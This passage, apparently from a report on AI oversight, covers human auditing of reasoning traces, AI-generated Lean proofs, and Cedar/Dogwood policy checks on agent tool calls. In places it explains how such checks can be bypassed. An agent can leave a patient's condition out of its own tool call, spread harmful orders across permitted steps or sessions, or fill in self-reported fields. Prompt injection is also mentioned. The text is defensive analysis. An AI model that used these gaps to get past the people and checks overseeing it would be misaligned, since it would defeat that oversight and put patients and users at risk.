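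Separate groups of 25 people each rated one kind of trace on a scale from 1 to 5:

| | R1 traces | Summaries | Explanations | Template |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "I could follow each step" (higher is better) | 3.46 | 4.54 | 4.28 | 4.84 |
| Mental demand (lower is better) | 4.65 | 2.87 | 2.92 | 2.31 |

In this experiment, three of the four models were most accurate after training on R1 traces, which people found the least clear. Models were least accurate after training on the template, which people found the clearest and which also suited checkers.

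However, the template records very little intermediate work, and a richer checkable format might do better. The result also varied with the task. On questions from a search engine, Qwen3-1.7B reached 26.3% accuracy after training on template traces, compared with 3.4% after training without traces.

The ratings measure how clear people found the traces, but Bhambri and colleagues did not test whether readers could find a mistake in them. A clear trace may also have little to do with the model's answer. On the questions about overlapping periods, Qwen3-1.7B was right 63.9% of the time after training on deliberately false template traces and 52.9% of the time after training on true ones.

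### Finding errors in differently organised traces

Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, tested whether readers could find mistakes. They recruited 50 people through announcements in university classes and showed them reasoning traces by GPT-5, some with one deliberately inserted error. Each participant looked for errors in six differently organised versions of the same problem.

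| Organisation of the trace | Found the faulty step | Reported an error in a correct trace | Chose it as their favourite |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain step-by-step reasoning | 95.5% | 7.7% | 22% |
| A plan, then its execution | 57.1% | 19.2% | 26% |
| A series of smaller problems | 90.5% | 20.8% | 22% |
| A general template, then its application | 52.2% | 17.4% | 14% |
| One of several traces, chosen by majority vote | 73.2% | 12.5% | 0% |
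| A direct answer | 60.0% | 12.5% | 6% |

People slightly preferred the version with a plan, but they missed far more errors in it than in plain reasoning. When asked which version made errors easiest to locate, people most often chose the series of smaller problems, but they also raised the most false alarms when checking it. An overseer therefore shouldn't choose a format by asking auditors which one they like.

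The exact percentages are less reliable. The 50 participants made only about 50 judgements of each version, divided between correct and faulty traces. False-alarm rates of 7.7% and 19.2% would fit two and five mistakes in 26 judgements. For one of the three sets of problems, the researchers could insert errors only into the smaller-problems and template versions, so the scores for those two partly reflect different questions from the other four. The experiment shows that adding visible structure can fail to help readers, but all six versions were in ordinary English, and none restricted what each line could state.

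### What these tests can show about professional auditors

Warren's participants had to work out themselves what followed from the statements, whereas a professional can have a program do this. An auditor could enter Ben's trace into a description-logic reasoner and learn that the second line doesn't follow. The low scores therefore probably overstate how often such an auditor would accept an invalid step. They are better evidence of how often people would make mistakes when writing and approving rules, because a reasoner doesn't check whether a formula says what its writer meant. A tool could still help by displaying an example patient with no prescriptions and prompting the user to decide whether rule B should hold for her.

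Tools can also help people read long traces in English. Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026), in *When the Chain Breaks*, surveyed nine experienced users of reasoning models, many of whom found traces too long and repetitive and could not connect conclusions to their premises. The researchers then built ReasonDiag, which links each step to its premises in a diagram, checks facts by searching the web, and checks inferences with a logic solver. Interviews with 16 users suggested that it helped them understand traces and find errors.

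Interviews can't show how many errors those users would still miss or how much time they would spend on false alarms. ReasonDiag flags a factual claim as an error even when it only fails to find a source or finds conflicting ones. Chen and colleagues chose this so that the tool would miss fewer errors, and they rely on the user to dismiss the false alarms.

False alarms would matter more in a hospital than in a laboratory, because real errors are probably rarer in a hospital. Suppose 10 of 1,000 traces contain an error, and auditors perform as Lim's participants did. If the traces used plain step-by-step reasoning, auditors would find nine or ten of the errors but also report about 76 that don't exist. If the traces gave a plan and then its execution, auditors would find about six and report about 190 that don't exist. Auditors who see so many false alarms might start to dismiss real errors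 too.

Professionals would have more practice than these participants and usually more than 45 seconds per trace, so they might do considerably better. They might also become careless after months of reading mostly correct traces, which a single session can't reveal. A hospital could test both possibilities by inserting known errors into a small share of its auditors' normal work, with their usual tools available, and counting how many they catch in each format.

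## Formal proofs by AI: free search followed by a mechanical check

Overseers can get checkable reasoning without making the language less expressive. A model can work in a language where no procedure settles every question, and search by any method, as long as it ends with a certificate that can be checked mechanically. Since 2025, AI systems have settled famous open problems in mathematics this way.

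### Finding an answer and checking one

In 1939 Ott-Heinrich Keller proposed the Jacobian conjecture, that a polynomial map always has a polynomial inverse if its Jacobian determinant, which measures how much the map stretches volume near each point, is a non-zero constant. In July 2026 Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's model Fable 5 found a counterexample, a three-dimensional map with such a determinant but no inverse, as The Next Web's *An AI just broke an 87-year-old maths problem* reported. The counterexample is a short certificate that a reader can check by computing the determinant and confirming that two different points map to the same point.

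A proof is a longer certificate. It has finitely many steps to test, so the check ends even in first-order logic.

| | Description-logic reasoner | Proof checker |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Input | statements and a question | statements, a conclusion and a proof |
| Source of the reasoning | the reasoner's own search | a person or model, using any method |
| Result if the conclusion does not follow | "no" | a rejected proof, though another might exist |
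| Code that has to be correct | the whole search program | the checker |

However, a failed search leaves the question open. If the hospital's assistant cannot prove that an order is safe, the order may be dangerous or the assistant may have stopped too early. It could try to prove that the order is unsafe, but in an expressive enough language some statements can be neither proved nor disproved. The hospital therefore needs a rule for unproved orders, such as sending them to a pharmacist.

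On the other hand, much less code has to be correct. KANDOR missed inferences for years because of faults in its reasoning program. A fault in a program that searches for proofs can waste time or produce a bad proof, but the checker will reject the bad proof.

### A short proof in Lean

Lean relies on the Curry–Howard correspondence, so it checks a proof by working out the proof's type and comparing it with the statement.

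Suppose Ana's record says only that she takes ibuprofen or naproxen. Once someone has declared names such as `ana` and `Prescribed`, this is a complete proof that rule A applies to her:

```
theorem ruleA_for_ana
    (h : Prescribed ana ibuprofen ∨ Prescribed ana naproxen)
    (k : HasCondition ana kidneyDisease)
    (i : InteractsWith ibuprofen kidneyDisease)
    (n : InteractsWith naproxen kidneyDisease) :
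    ∃ d c, Prescribed ana d ∧ HasCondition ana c ∧ InteractsWith d c :=
  h.elim
    (fun p => ⟨ibuprofen, kidneyDisease, p, k, i⟩)
    (fun p => ⟨naproxen, kidneyDisease, p, k, n⟩)
```

The lines labelled h, k, i and n are the premises, and the line that begins with ∃ is the conclusion. The rest is the proof, which Lean checks as follows:

1. `h.elim` is reasoning by cases. It needs one proof of the conclusion that assumes ibuprofen and another that assumes naproxen.
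2. In the ibuprofen case, Lean replaces d with ibuprofen and c with kidney disease. The conclusion then has three parts, and p, k and i match them exactly.
3. In the naproxen case, it does the same with p, k and n.

If the model had ended the proof with `i` instead of `n`, Lean would have rejected it, because `i` is about the wrong drug. The model had to identify the two cases and pick a drug and a condition in each, while Lean only had to compare expressions.

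### What users have to trust

Longer proofs usually rely on tactics, programs that fill in missing steps. Lean turns the result into a full proof in a small core language, and a component called the kernel checks that proof. A bug in a tactic therefore doesn't make a false theorem pass. Programmers have also written independent kernels, so users can check the same proof with several of them.

A Lean file can contain the word `sorry` in place of a proof, and it can add new axioms. Users therefore have Lean list everything a theorem assumes without proof. Most modern proofs use three standard axioms. The first makes two statements equal if each implies the other, the second lets a proof choose an element from any non-empty collection, and the third makes related elements equal once a proof groups them together.

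Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows why the list matters. The security company found a mismatch between the logical definition of a Lean function for cutting up text and its compiled code. For a one-character slice at an extremely distant position, the definition gave an empty string, but the compiled code returned the whole text. A user could prove that the slice was empty, use the compiled code to "prove" that it was not, and derive anything from the contradiction, including Fermat's Last Theorem. The kernel was not at fault. The trick needed an option called `native_decide`, which requires users to trust the compiler as well, and the option appeared as a fourth axiom in the list. Lean's developers fixed the mismatch within five days.

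Lean's guarantee that every check ends is also slightly weaker than the ideal. In some steps, the kernel must calculate whether two expressions are equal, and Mario Carneiro proved in 2019 that no algorithm can decide all such equalities under Lean's rules. In practice, users set time limits. In one comparison in *h1* (2026), a paper on automated theorem proving, every attempt at one of six problems ran into Lean timeouts.

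### Results found in prose and formalised afterwards

OpenAI's best-known proofs of 2026 were first written in ordinary mathematical prose. *OpenAI公布数学、计算机和物理学3项新发现* (张, 2026) gives the company's dates. OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, which concerns how sharply waves can focus, on 18 October and had the proof in Lean the next day. The refutation of the exponential-time hypothesis also took one day to formalise. The proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory is mathematically well defined took longer. The prose version is dated 9 September, and the formal one was ready on 16 October.

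OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives more detail about the search. The problem is whether the equations for fluid motion can break down, with speeds that grow without limit in a finite time. OpenAI gave groups of agents different versions of the question, some of which called for a proof and others for a disproof, and then passed useful ideas between groups. About 10,000 agents worked at once in the group that found the breakdown. They finished about 88 hours after the first agents started, and another model, GPT-6 Astra, took 17 more hours to formalise and verify the proof in Lean.

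People had already written a prose proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and Claude formalised a simplified version of Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof in 11 days. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, humans wrote no mathematics for the formalisation except the one-line statement of the theorem, though they sometimes commented on priorities. Claude agents wrote the intermediate statements, and other agents usually checked that each was true before any agent tried to prove it, which caught several false statements early.

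### Results searched for in Lean

Other systems search for a formal proof from the start. A model writes Lean code, Lean reports any errors, and the model tries again. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) lists several such systems. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. AxiomProver and Numina-Lean-Agent each solved all 12 problems of the 2025 Putnam competition for undergraduates, and AxiomProver has also proved a previously open conjecture in algebra.

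AlphaProof Nexus, a later DeepMind system, solved nine open problems posed by Paul Erdős. *Eureka* (2026), which presents a public theorem-proving service, notes that a basic loop between a model and Lean solved the same nine, but at greater cost on the hardest ones. The service uses an open-weight model to search for proofs and a shared pool of Lean workers to check its attempts. Its tests included PutnamBench, a collection of past competition problems.

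Many systems now mix the two methods. Aristotle, another prover, combines formal search with informal reasoning. Anthropic reports that Claude has formalised many of its recent results while still working on their proofs, and that it seems to use the partial formal proofs to test its ideas. In December 2026, the company published its counterexample to the invariant subspace problem as a paper and a Lean proof together.

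### Time, cost and errors on the two routes

| Result | Route | Time | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Navier–Stokes | prose, then Lean | 88 hours, then 17 | about 130 billion output tokens |
| Local smoothing | prose, then Lean | one day to formalise | not published |
| Fermat's Last Theorem | existing prose, then Lean | 11 days | about 6 billion output tokens |
| PutnamBench problems | Lean from the start | not comparable | $0.17 per problem, failures included |

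The prose approach has produced the more famous results, but the comparison isn't fair. OpenAI used an unreleased model and thousands of agents on Navier–Stokes, while Eureka's token charges were only $0.17 per PutnamBench problem. Competition problems are also far easier than Millennium Prize problems.

Some of the advantage probably comes from the language. A prose argument can rely on any published theorem, but a formal one can use only what someone has formalised. For Fermat's Last Theorem, Claude had to write 13 million lines of Lean, more than five times the size of Mathlib, the main community library. An agent searching only in Lean would have to build that background before it knew whether its idea worked. Formalising after the search avoids this problem, and formalisation is getting faster. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that by November Anthropic could repeat the 11-day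 job in 30 hours.

The cost figures for frontier results are also incomplete. OpenAI said that each of the ten results it announced around the start of August cost less than $2,000, but Willison (2026), in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, points out that OpenAI did not report how many problems it had spent that much on without success.

Prose proofs that haven't been formalised are much less reliable. *LeanMarathon* (2026) cites a DeepMind sweep of Erdős problems in which only 13 of 200 graded candidate solutions (6.5%) were "meaningfully correct". On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 articles of new results, on which its models had spent an average of three hours each. About a third had formal proofs, leaving roughly 480 without. OpenAI warned in its notes that "some of the unformalized results could have issues" (quoted in Fortnow, *OpenAI Math Collection*, 2026).

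Papers written by people contain errors too. When the company Axiom Math formalised the classification of finite simple groups, a result spread over tens of thousands of pages, it found 96 mistakes, all minor and correctable, in 47 published papers.

For an overseer, the main lesson is that a proof can be made checkable without restricting the search for it. The model that solved Navier–Stokes could reason and exchange messages in any form, and it used a formal language only at the end. Verification then took about a sixth of the total time. This approach requires a model that can translate its own proof into Lean, which few models could do for research mathematics before the summer of 2026.

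### Whether the formal statement is the intended one

Lean's kernel, like any other checker, will accept a valid proof of a mistranslated rule. Some mistranslations are hard to spot. In Lean, subtraction of natural numbers never goes below zero, so 2 − 3 equals 0. Suppose the hospital wants to prove that no patient exceeds the daily limit for a drug and writes this as

$$\text{limit}-\text{dose}\ge 0.$$

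If both quantities are natural numbers, this is true of every patient. With a limit of 2,400 mg and a dose of 3,000 mg, Lean calculates a remaining allowance of 0 and accepts the proof.

This problem is manageable in much of mathematics because a reader has to check only the final statement and the definitions it uses. Fermat's Last Theorem needs nothing beyond whole numbers, addition and powers:

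$$a^n+b^n\ne c^n\quad\text{for all positive whole numbers } a,b,c \text{ and all } n>2.$$

Claude's proof contains 29,511 theorems, many about advanced objects such as modular curves. If Claude had defined one of those objects oddly, the final theorem would still be true. Anthropic also used a program to confirm that the final theorem's statement was the same as Mathlib's. For OpenAI's ten August results, a reader has twelve formal statements to check instead of 249 pages of argument, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*.

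Other statements depend on more delicate definitions. The invariant subspace problem is whether every bounded linear operator on a Hilbert space, an infinite-dimensional space with lengths and angles, maps some smaller, nonzero closed subspace into itself. In the 1980s, mathematicians built operators that don't, but only on Banach spaces, which need not have angles. If Claude's Lean statement had been about Banach spaces, the proof would have been valid but not new.

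*GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) tested this by expanding every definition in the statement, and found that the statement was about Hilbert spaces. The auditors also removed the word "closed". Without that word the result is false, because the linear combinations of a vector and its repeated images under the operator always form an invariant subspace smaller than the whole space, though usually not a closed one. Lean correctly rejected the proof of the altered statement. The original proof passed checks by three separate kernels and used only the three standard axioms.

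A certificate may also cover less than the paper it comes with. In December 2026 OpenAI released a disproof of the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. The counterexample is a space with the overall shape of a four-dimensional sphere but a different smooth structure. According to GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026), Lean accepted a proof that one such space exists, while the six accompanying papers conclude that there are infinitely many.

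A certificate also doesn't have to explain anything. Benjamin Friedman argues in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026) that believing a theorem because Lean accepted it is still basically an appeal to authority. He believes such theorems, but would not say that he knows them until he has studied the proofs. Thirty-two mathematicians who met at Harvard in October took a similar view, and Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) recommends formal proof as a supplement to existing practice. A hospital might accept less understanding than a mathematician wants, as long as it is sure of the statement and the premises.

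### Certificates for the behaviour of AI systems

In 2024 David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed, in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, to demand certificates for what AI systems do in the world. Their framework has three parts: a world model that describes how actions affect the world, a safety specification that defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. For the hospital, the proof might establish that

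$$P(\text{serious harm}\mid\text{the assistant's orders, the world model})\le\frac{1}{100{,}000}.$$

The world model would have to describe how drugs act in the body, and the specification would have to define serious harm.

The British research agency ARIA put £59 million into Safeguarded AI, a programme based on this idea and directed by Dalrymple. The programme was aimed at uses such as running an electricity grid, where engineers already have good mathematical models.

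Andrew Dickson set out the main objections in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). A proof is about symbols, so it guarantees something about the world only if the symbols describe the world accurately. Nobody has a model of the human body detailed enough to predict what an arbitrary molecule will do to it, and nobody could measure a patient's starting state precisely enough to use one. Suppose the hospital's world model assumes that every patient's kidneys clear at least 30 millilitres of blood a minute, but Ana's clear only 15. The drug then builds up in her blood even though the proof is valid.

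Supporters of the proposal reply that a world model can be cautious instead of exact. It could cover every clearance rate from 5 to 150, and the proof would have to hold for all of them. The hospital could also monitor patients and hand control to a doctor whenever a measurement falls outside the model's range. Engineers certify bridges in a similar way, relying on safety margins instead of perfect knowledge of the steel.

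This reply works best where people already know which variables matter. A wider range protects against errors in the variables that the model includes, but not against a missing one, such as a herbal remedy that nobody recorded. The verifier can also approve fewer orders as the range widens, and a range wide enough to cover every patient might rule out ibuprofen altogether.

Dickson also doubted that AI would help much with such models before it became dangerous. The 2026 results show that AI systems can now write very long proofs, which removes most of the doubt about one part of the framework, but they provide little evidence about the other two. Mathematicians had agreed on the statement of the Navier–Stokes problem long before any agent worked on it, whereas a hospital would have to write its own definition of serious harm and defend its model of the patient.

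### A checkable language for scientific argument

Most scientific claims cannot be proved, however good the model, because later evidence can overturn them. In September, He and Liu (2026) presented LARA, a language they designed for such claims, in *Beyond Natural Language*. Its checker separates whether an argument is complete from whether anyone should accept its conclusion.

In their running example, a new method scores 0.74 on a test and an older one scores 0.71. The author claims that the new method improves accuracy. The rules for such experiments require answers to three questions: whether the comparison was random, whether it had enough data, and whether the result holds elsewhere. If the last answer is missing, the claim has no complete argument, and the checker gives it the status "gap".

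Now suppose the author supplies the answer, but also declares an objection based on an experiment in which the improvement disappeared on different data. The checker proceeds as follows:

1. It accepts every argument that faces no objection. Here, that includes the objection itself.
2. It marks the arguments that these attack as defeated, so the case for the new method fails.
3. It accepts any argument whose attackers have all been defeated, and repeats the process until nothing changes.

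The claim's status is now "defeated", while the smaller claim that 0.71 is less than 0.74 remains "justified". If someone showed that the failed experiment had used the wrong data, and declared this as an attack on the objection, the original claim would no longer be defeated. Two arguments that attack only each other leave a claim "contested".

The checker can always decide whether an argument has the support it needs, because the author must name the rule, the premises and the answer to each question. The checker only compares these with the declared rules, and passes strict steps such as arithmetic to small certificate checkers. The repetition must also end, because each round settles at least one more argument. He and Liu report that a recheck takes milliseconds, and they proved most of the language's general properties in about 117,000 lines of Lean.

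LARA restricts the form of an argument much more than its content. An author can attach any English sentence to a formal claim, and the checker does not verify that the sentence matches the claim or that a measurement is accurate. It also counts an objection only if someone declares it. In the example, a research agent that recorded the failed experiment as evidence but did not declare it as an objection would still receive the status "justified" for its claim.

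## Deployed systems that check actions and rules in a restricted language

A hospital could check only the actions its assistant attempts, without restricting how the assistant reasons. To order a drug, a language model writes a tool call, a structured request such as "place an order: patient Ana, drug ibuprofen", which ordinary software carries out. That software can first check the request against rules written in a small formal language. The people who write the rules must use that language, but the model can reason in any form.

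Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, sells such a check for AI agents. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) announced its release in March. The product intercepts each tool call an agent sends through Amazon's gateway and allows or denies it. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* explains that the check is outside the model because a model can mistake text in a document for an instruction, so it can't be responsible for enforcing its own limits.

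### A drug order in Cedar

The rules are in Cedar, an open-source language for permissions that AWS designed. Like the medical terminology SNOMED CT, it is a restricted language in large-scale use. Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues (2024), in *Cedar*, set out its grammar and its decision procedure. Each policy permits or forbids certain requests. A request names a principal (who is asking), an action, a resource (what the action affects) and a context with further details. The hospital's three rules might look like this for a new order:

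```
// Policy 1
permit (principal == Agent::"ward-assistant",
        action == Action::"PlaceOrder", resource is Patient)
when { context.drug.approved };

// Policy 2
forbid (principal, action == Action::"PlaceOrder", resource is Patient)
when { context.drug.interactsWith.containsAny(resource.conditions) };

// Policy 3
forbid (principal, action == Action::"PlaceOrder", resource is Patient)
when { resource has allergy };
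```

The operator `containsAny` tests whether two sets overlap, so Policy 2 applies rule A to a single order. Description logics with only "some", "all" and "not" could not state rule A for patients in general. Policy 2 can do so easily for one order because the request has already fixed the patient and the drug. Policy 3 tests only whether the record has an allergy field, not whether the patient has an allergy.

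Suppose the assistant tries to order ibuprofen for Ana, who has kidney disease:

1. The hospital's software holds the tool call. It sends Cedar the request, Ana's record and the drug list's entry for ibuprofen.
2. Ibuprofen is approved, so Policy 1 applies.
3. Ibuprofen interacts with kidney disease, which is in Ana's record, so Policy 2 applies.
4. Ana's record has no allergy field, so Policy 3 does not apply.
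5. Cedar allows a request only if at least one permit policy applies and no forbid policy does. Policy 2 applies, so Cedar denies the order and reports Policy 2 as the reason.

If evaluating a policy causes an error, Cedar ignores that policy, so an error can disable a prohibition. Suppose Ana's record is missing from the data. Policy 2 fails because it can't look up her conditions, and Policy 3 has no allergy field to check. Policy 1 needs only the drug's entry, so it still applies, and Cedar allows the order. Cedar's validator catches misspelled fields and similar mistakes in advance, but its guarantee assumes that every person and thing in the request exists in the data. The hospital could avoid this problem by moving the interaction test into Policy 1 as an exception, so that an error would disable the permission instead of the prohibition.

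The check's reliability also depends on where its data comes from. In AWS's example of a shop's assistant, the customer's status comes from an identity token that the model can't alter, but the model writes the order quantity. If the hospital let its assistant list Ana's conditions in the tool call, the assistant could leave out kidney disease and the order would pass the check.

### What Cedar gives up so that policies can be analysed

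Cedar has no loops, can't change data and has no memory of earlier requests. It can multiply numbers only by constants. AWS's *How we designed Cedar to be intuitive to use, fast, and safe* reports that a decision usually takes time proportional to the size of the input, but can take up to quadratic time when policies compare sets.

The restrictions also let a program answer questions about all possible requests. To compare two sets of policies, P and Q, Cedar's compiler translates them into a logical formula and has a solver look for a request and some data for which

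$$\text{allow}_P(\text{request},\text{data})\ne\text{allow}_Q(\text{request},\text{data}).$$

If there are no cases where the two sets differ, they are equivalent. Otherwise the solver returns an example of such a case. AWS's tool can also report that a new set is more permissive than the old one, which is close to subsumption between concepts.

This helps with edits that look stricter than they are. Suppose the hospital permits orders unless the drug interacts with a patient's condition, and someone changes the exception to "interacts with a condition and the dose exceeds 1,200 mg". The policy is longer, but it now permits low doses of ibuprofen for patients with kidney disease. AWS gives a similar example where adding a condition permits a discount on 73 units of a limited-edition product.

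The hardest part of the translation concerns groups. Cedar lets teams belong to other teams, but never in a circle. Without that information, the solver might propose a case in which team A belongs to B and B belongs to A, which can't happen. The obvious remedy is a statement that *for every* team, the team does not belong to itself. Cutler and colleagues found that such "for every" statements make the problem undecidable and cause timeouts. Their solution relies on the lack of loops. A policy can refer to only finitely many things, so the compiler states the condition separately for each of them. In this example it needs to cover only A and B:

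- A does not belong to A, and B does not belong to B.
- If A belongs to B, then A also belongs to everything that B belongs to, and vice versa.

These are enough to rule out the circle, because if A belonged to B and B to A, A would belong to itself.

Cutler and colleagues proved by hand that this analysis is sound and complete. In 2024 they were still working on a machine-checked proof. They had already proved several properties of the decision procedure in Lean, including that a forbid policy always overrides a permit policy.

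Customers run a Rust program that nobody has proved correct. *How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) describes testing it against the Lean model on millions of random inputs a day. Work on the proofs exposed four bugs, and testing exposed 21 more.

The published performance figures come mostly from AWS employees. In their tests, comparing two versions of a Cedar policy set took 75 milliseconds on average. Cedar also made decisions 43 to 81 times as fast as Rego, a more expressive policy language. Rego builds on the database language Datalog, and no algorithm can determine in every case whether two Datalog programs are equivalent.

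Customers can also describe a rule in English and have a model write the Cedar policy. The validator then checks that the policy refers to real tools and fields, and the analyser flags policies that allow everything, deny everything or contain impossible conditions. For example, the analyser would flag a policy that requires a customer to have both gold and platinum status. It would not flag a dose limit of 24,000 mg that should have been 2,400 mg, because the policy would still allow some requests and deny others.

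### Automated Reasoning checks on written answers

Another Amazon product, Automated Reasoning checks, tests a model's text rather than its actions. A customer uploads a document, such as the hospital's drug policy, and a model turns it into variables and rules, which people can review and edit. A variable's value can be true or false, a number, or a choice from a list. When the assistant answers a question, models translate the exchange into premises P and a claim C, and a solver checks these against the rules R.

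Suppose R contains the rule "if the patient takes ibuprofen and has kidney disease, there is an interaction":

| Result | Meaning | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Valid | C follows from R and P | The text mentions both facts and claims an interaction |
| Invalid | The opposite of C follows | The text mentions both facts and claims there is no interaction |
| Satisfiable | Neither follows | The text mentions only ibuprofen and claims there is no interaction |
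| Impossible | R and P contradict each other | The text describes kidney disease as both present and absent |

The service can also report that its translations disagree or that the problem is too complex to settle in time.

The language has no "every" or "some" for making statements about Ana's drugs as a group. To state rule B, the hospital would need a single variable such as `allDrugsApproved`, and the translating model would have to determine whether it was true. The solver would check only the easy inference from that value. With a rule about two named facts, like the one in the table, the solver does much more of the reasoning.

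Amazon advertises verification accuracy of up to 99%, but this is a seller's best-case figure, and a hospital would need to test the service on its own documents. Mistranslation is a risk here too. If the translator omits Ana's kidney disease, the service returns "satisfiable" instead of "invalid" for a false claim that there is no interaction.

### Harmful sequences of permitted actions

Cedar evaluates one request at a time, so an agent can do harm through a series of actions that are each allowed. If the daily limit for ibuprofen is 2,400 mg and the agent places three orders of 1,000 mg, a Cedar policy that compares each order with the limit will allow all three, even though they total 3,000 mg.

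AWS released a second language, Dogwood, in August 2026 to deal with this. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) reports that Dogwood policies can test whether something happened within a period, how many times it happened, or what a running total comes to. Every Cedar policy is also a Dogwood policy. AWS built a separate language because Cedar's analysis tools do not work on conditions about the past. Once a policy set includes such a condition, customers lose formal analysis for the whole set.

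Rules that depend on an agent's earlier actions are easy to get wrong. InfoQ describes an agent with a $5,000 cap that sends three transfers of $2,000 at the same moment. A policy that adds up completed transfers allows all three, because none has completed yet, while a policy that adds up requested transfers denies the third. The two policies differ by one word, and no analyser is available to detect the difference.

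AWS's product documentation, *Temporal policies*, lists further limits. A policy can contain at most three of these operators, and each can look back at most 24 hours. These limits are a modern example of Doyle and Patil's 1991 suggestion that designers could limit a construct instead of banning it. The product also keeps a separate history for each session, and the caller supplies the session's identifier. If the hospital's software started a new session for every conversation, the assistant could order 2,000 mg in each of two conversations without breaking the daily limit in either.

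### Working out which sequences to forbid

Someone has to think of a harmful sequence of actions before they can write a rule against it in any language. In *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026) adapt System-Theoretic Process Analysis, a method from aviation safety used to look for accidents that arise from interactions between parts that each work properly.

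Their example is an agent that resolves clashes in a calendar. A user books an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease, which clashes with a meeting. The agent moves the meeting and emails a colleague, giving the appointment as the reason. The analysis goes from people to rules:

1. List everyone affected, including the other people at the meeting.
2. List what each of them values, such as privacy or prompt notice.
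3. Turn each value into a possible loss, such as a leak of private information.
4. Identify behaviour that could cause the loss, and write a requirement against it.
5. Turn the requirement into a formal rule about data or the order of tool calls.

The results here are two rules: no email may include information private from its recipient, and the agent must email every participant directly after changing an event. Cedar can't require an action, as the second rule does, because it can only allow or deny what an agent has already requested. For uncertain cases, Doshi and colleagues suggest asking the user to confirm.

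The researchers tested a small model of the agent in Alloy, a tool that searches every sequence of steps up to a chosen length. Alloy quickly found a leak when the rules were left out but none when they were included, and the rules still allowed harmless sequences. This result is preliminary, applies to a model of the agent rather than the agent itself, and assumes that every piece of data has a correct label such as "private". Reliable labels are hard to get, because once a language model has read a private entry, that entry could influence anything the model writes afterwards.

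If a cautious developer forbade all emails after the agent had read the calendar, the agent could never move a meeting, because it has to read the calendar to find a clash and the other rule requires an email after each change. Doshi and colleagues mention hiding unrelated entries from the model as a more flexible option.

### Can models tell which rules code can check?

The hospital's three rules are simple enough for people to sort by hand into those that code can check, such as "every prescription is on the approved list", and those that need judgement, such as "the benefit outweighs the risk". A bank or hospital that has to follow thousands of outside regulations might want a model to do the sorting.

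*Not Self-Decidable* (Rhodes, 2026) tested whether language models can tell which rules are decidable. Rhodes calls a rule decidable if a fixed procedure can settle it from stated facts without interpretation. "Decidable" has a stricter meaning in logic, so "mechanical" is a clearer word here. Claude Sonnet, Claude Opus, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B classified each of 832 conditions several times, for about 22,000 labels in total. The conditions came from six collections, including the EU AI Act, guidance from an American financial regulator and the rules of a deployed credit agent.

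Rhodes measured agreement between pairs of models with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. Kappa was 0.92 to 0.99 on clear cases but only 0.20 to 0.50 on regulations. No model was reliably cautious. GPT-4o treated 1% of the judgement calls in regulations as mechanical, but it treated 71% of those in the credit agent's rules that way, more than any of the other three models did.

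The credit agent's rules often name a data field that the agent itself fills in, such as `customer_consent_logged`. Code can check this field mechanically, but the check only confirms that the agent reported consent. A hospital rule that depended on an `allergyChecked` field would have the same weakness.

More detailed instructions made the models agree more often on regulations, but the answers they agreed on were often wrong. On 71 conditions where the new instructions made the models unanimous, they were right 57.7% of the time. Labeling every condition "mechanical" would have been right 74.6% of the time.

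Rhodes then tried a procedure that writes code for each rule and tests the code. The code must read only fields that the agent can't write, its verdict must change when relevant facts change, and its verdict must stay the same when someone rewords the record. On the 73 conditions from the credit agent, of which 49 were mechanical, the results were:

| Method | Rules given to code | Judgement calls among them | Share correct |
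| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At least three of four models agree | 53 | 9 | 83.0% |
| All four models agree | 41 | 7 | 82.9% |
| Tests of the code itself | 20 | 3 | 85.0% |

Testing the code let through fewer mistakes mainly because it accepted fewer rules. Rhodes acknowledges that testing missed the study's target of being more accurate than unanimous agreement while handling a similar number of rules.

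The study has other limits. A language model supplied the reference labels for the regulations, although disagreement was also high on 53 rules that a person had labelled. The figures for the credit agent rest on only 24 judgement calls, and the study counted 20 of the agent's rules as judgement although they needed both code and judgement. The four models are old by late 2026. A newer reasoning model did worse on the credit agent's rules, treating 92% of the judgement calls as mechanical, but one model is weak evidence about the current generation. For now, a hospital should have people decide which rules code should handle, at least where a mistake could hurt someone.

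### A formal plan with informal steps

Many tasks mix both kinds of rule. For these tasks, NormCode, a language for planning work by AI models, makes the plan formal and leaves individual steps to a model. A plan for Ana might list her drugs, have a model judge the risk of each, and collect the verdicts. A program runs the loop and passes data between steps, so it can't skip a drug on the list, but nothing checks the model's judgement about each drug.

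NormCode also gives each step only the inputs that the plan passes to it. If the step that assesses ibuprofen receives Ana's test results but not the consultant's remark that he is happy with the order, the remark can't have influenced that step's verdict. This is evidence about the model's reasons that doesn't depend on what the model writes about them. This method works only if people can predict which information a step should have, and it doesn't show how the model used the test results.

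### Facts that arrive later, and reasons

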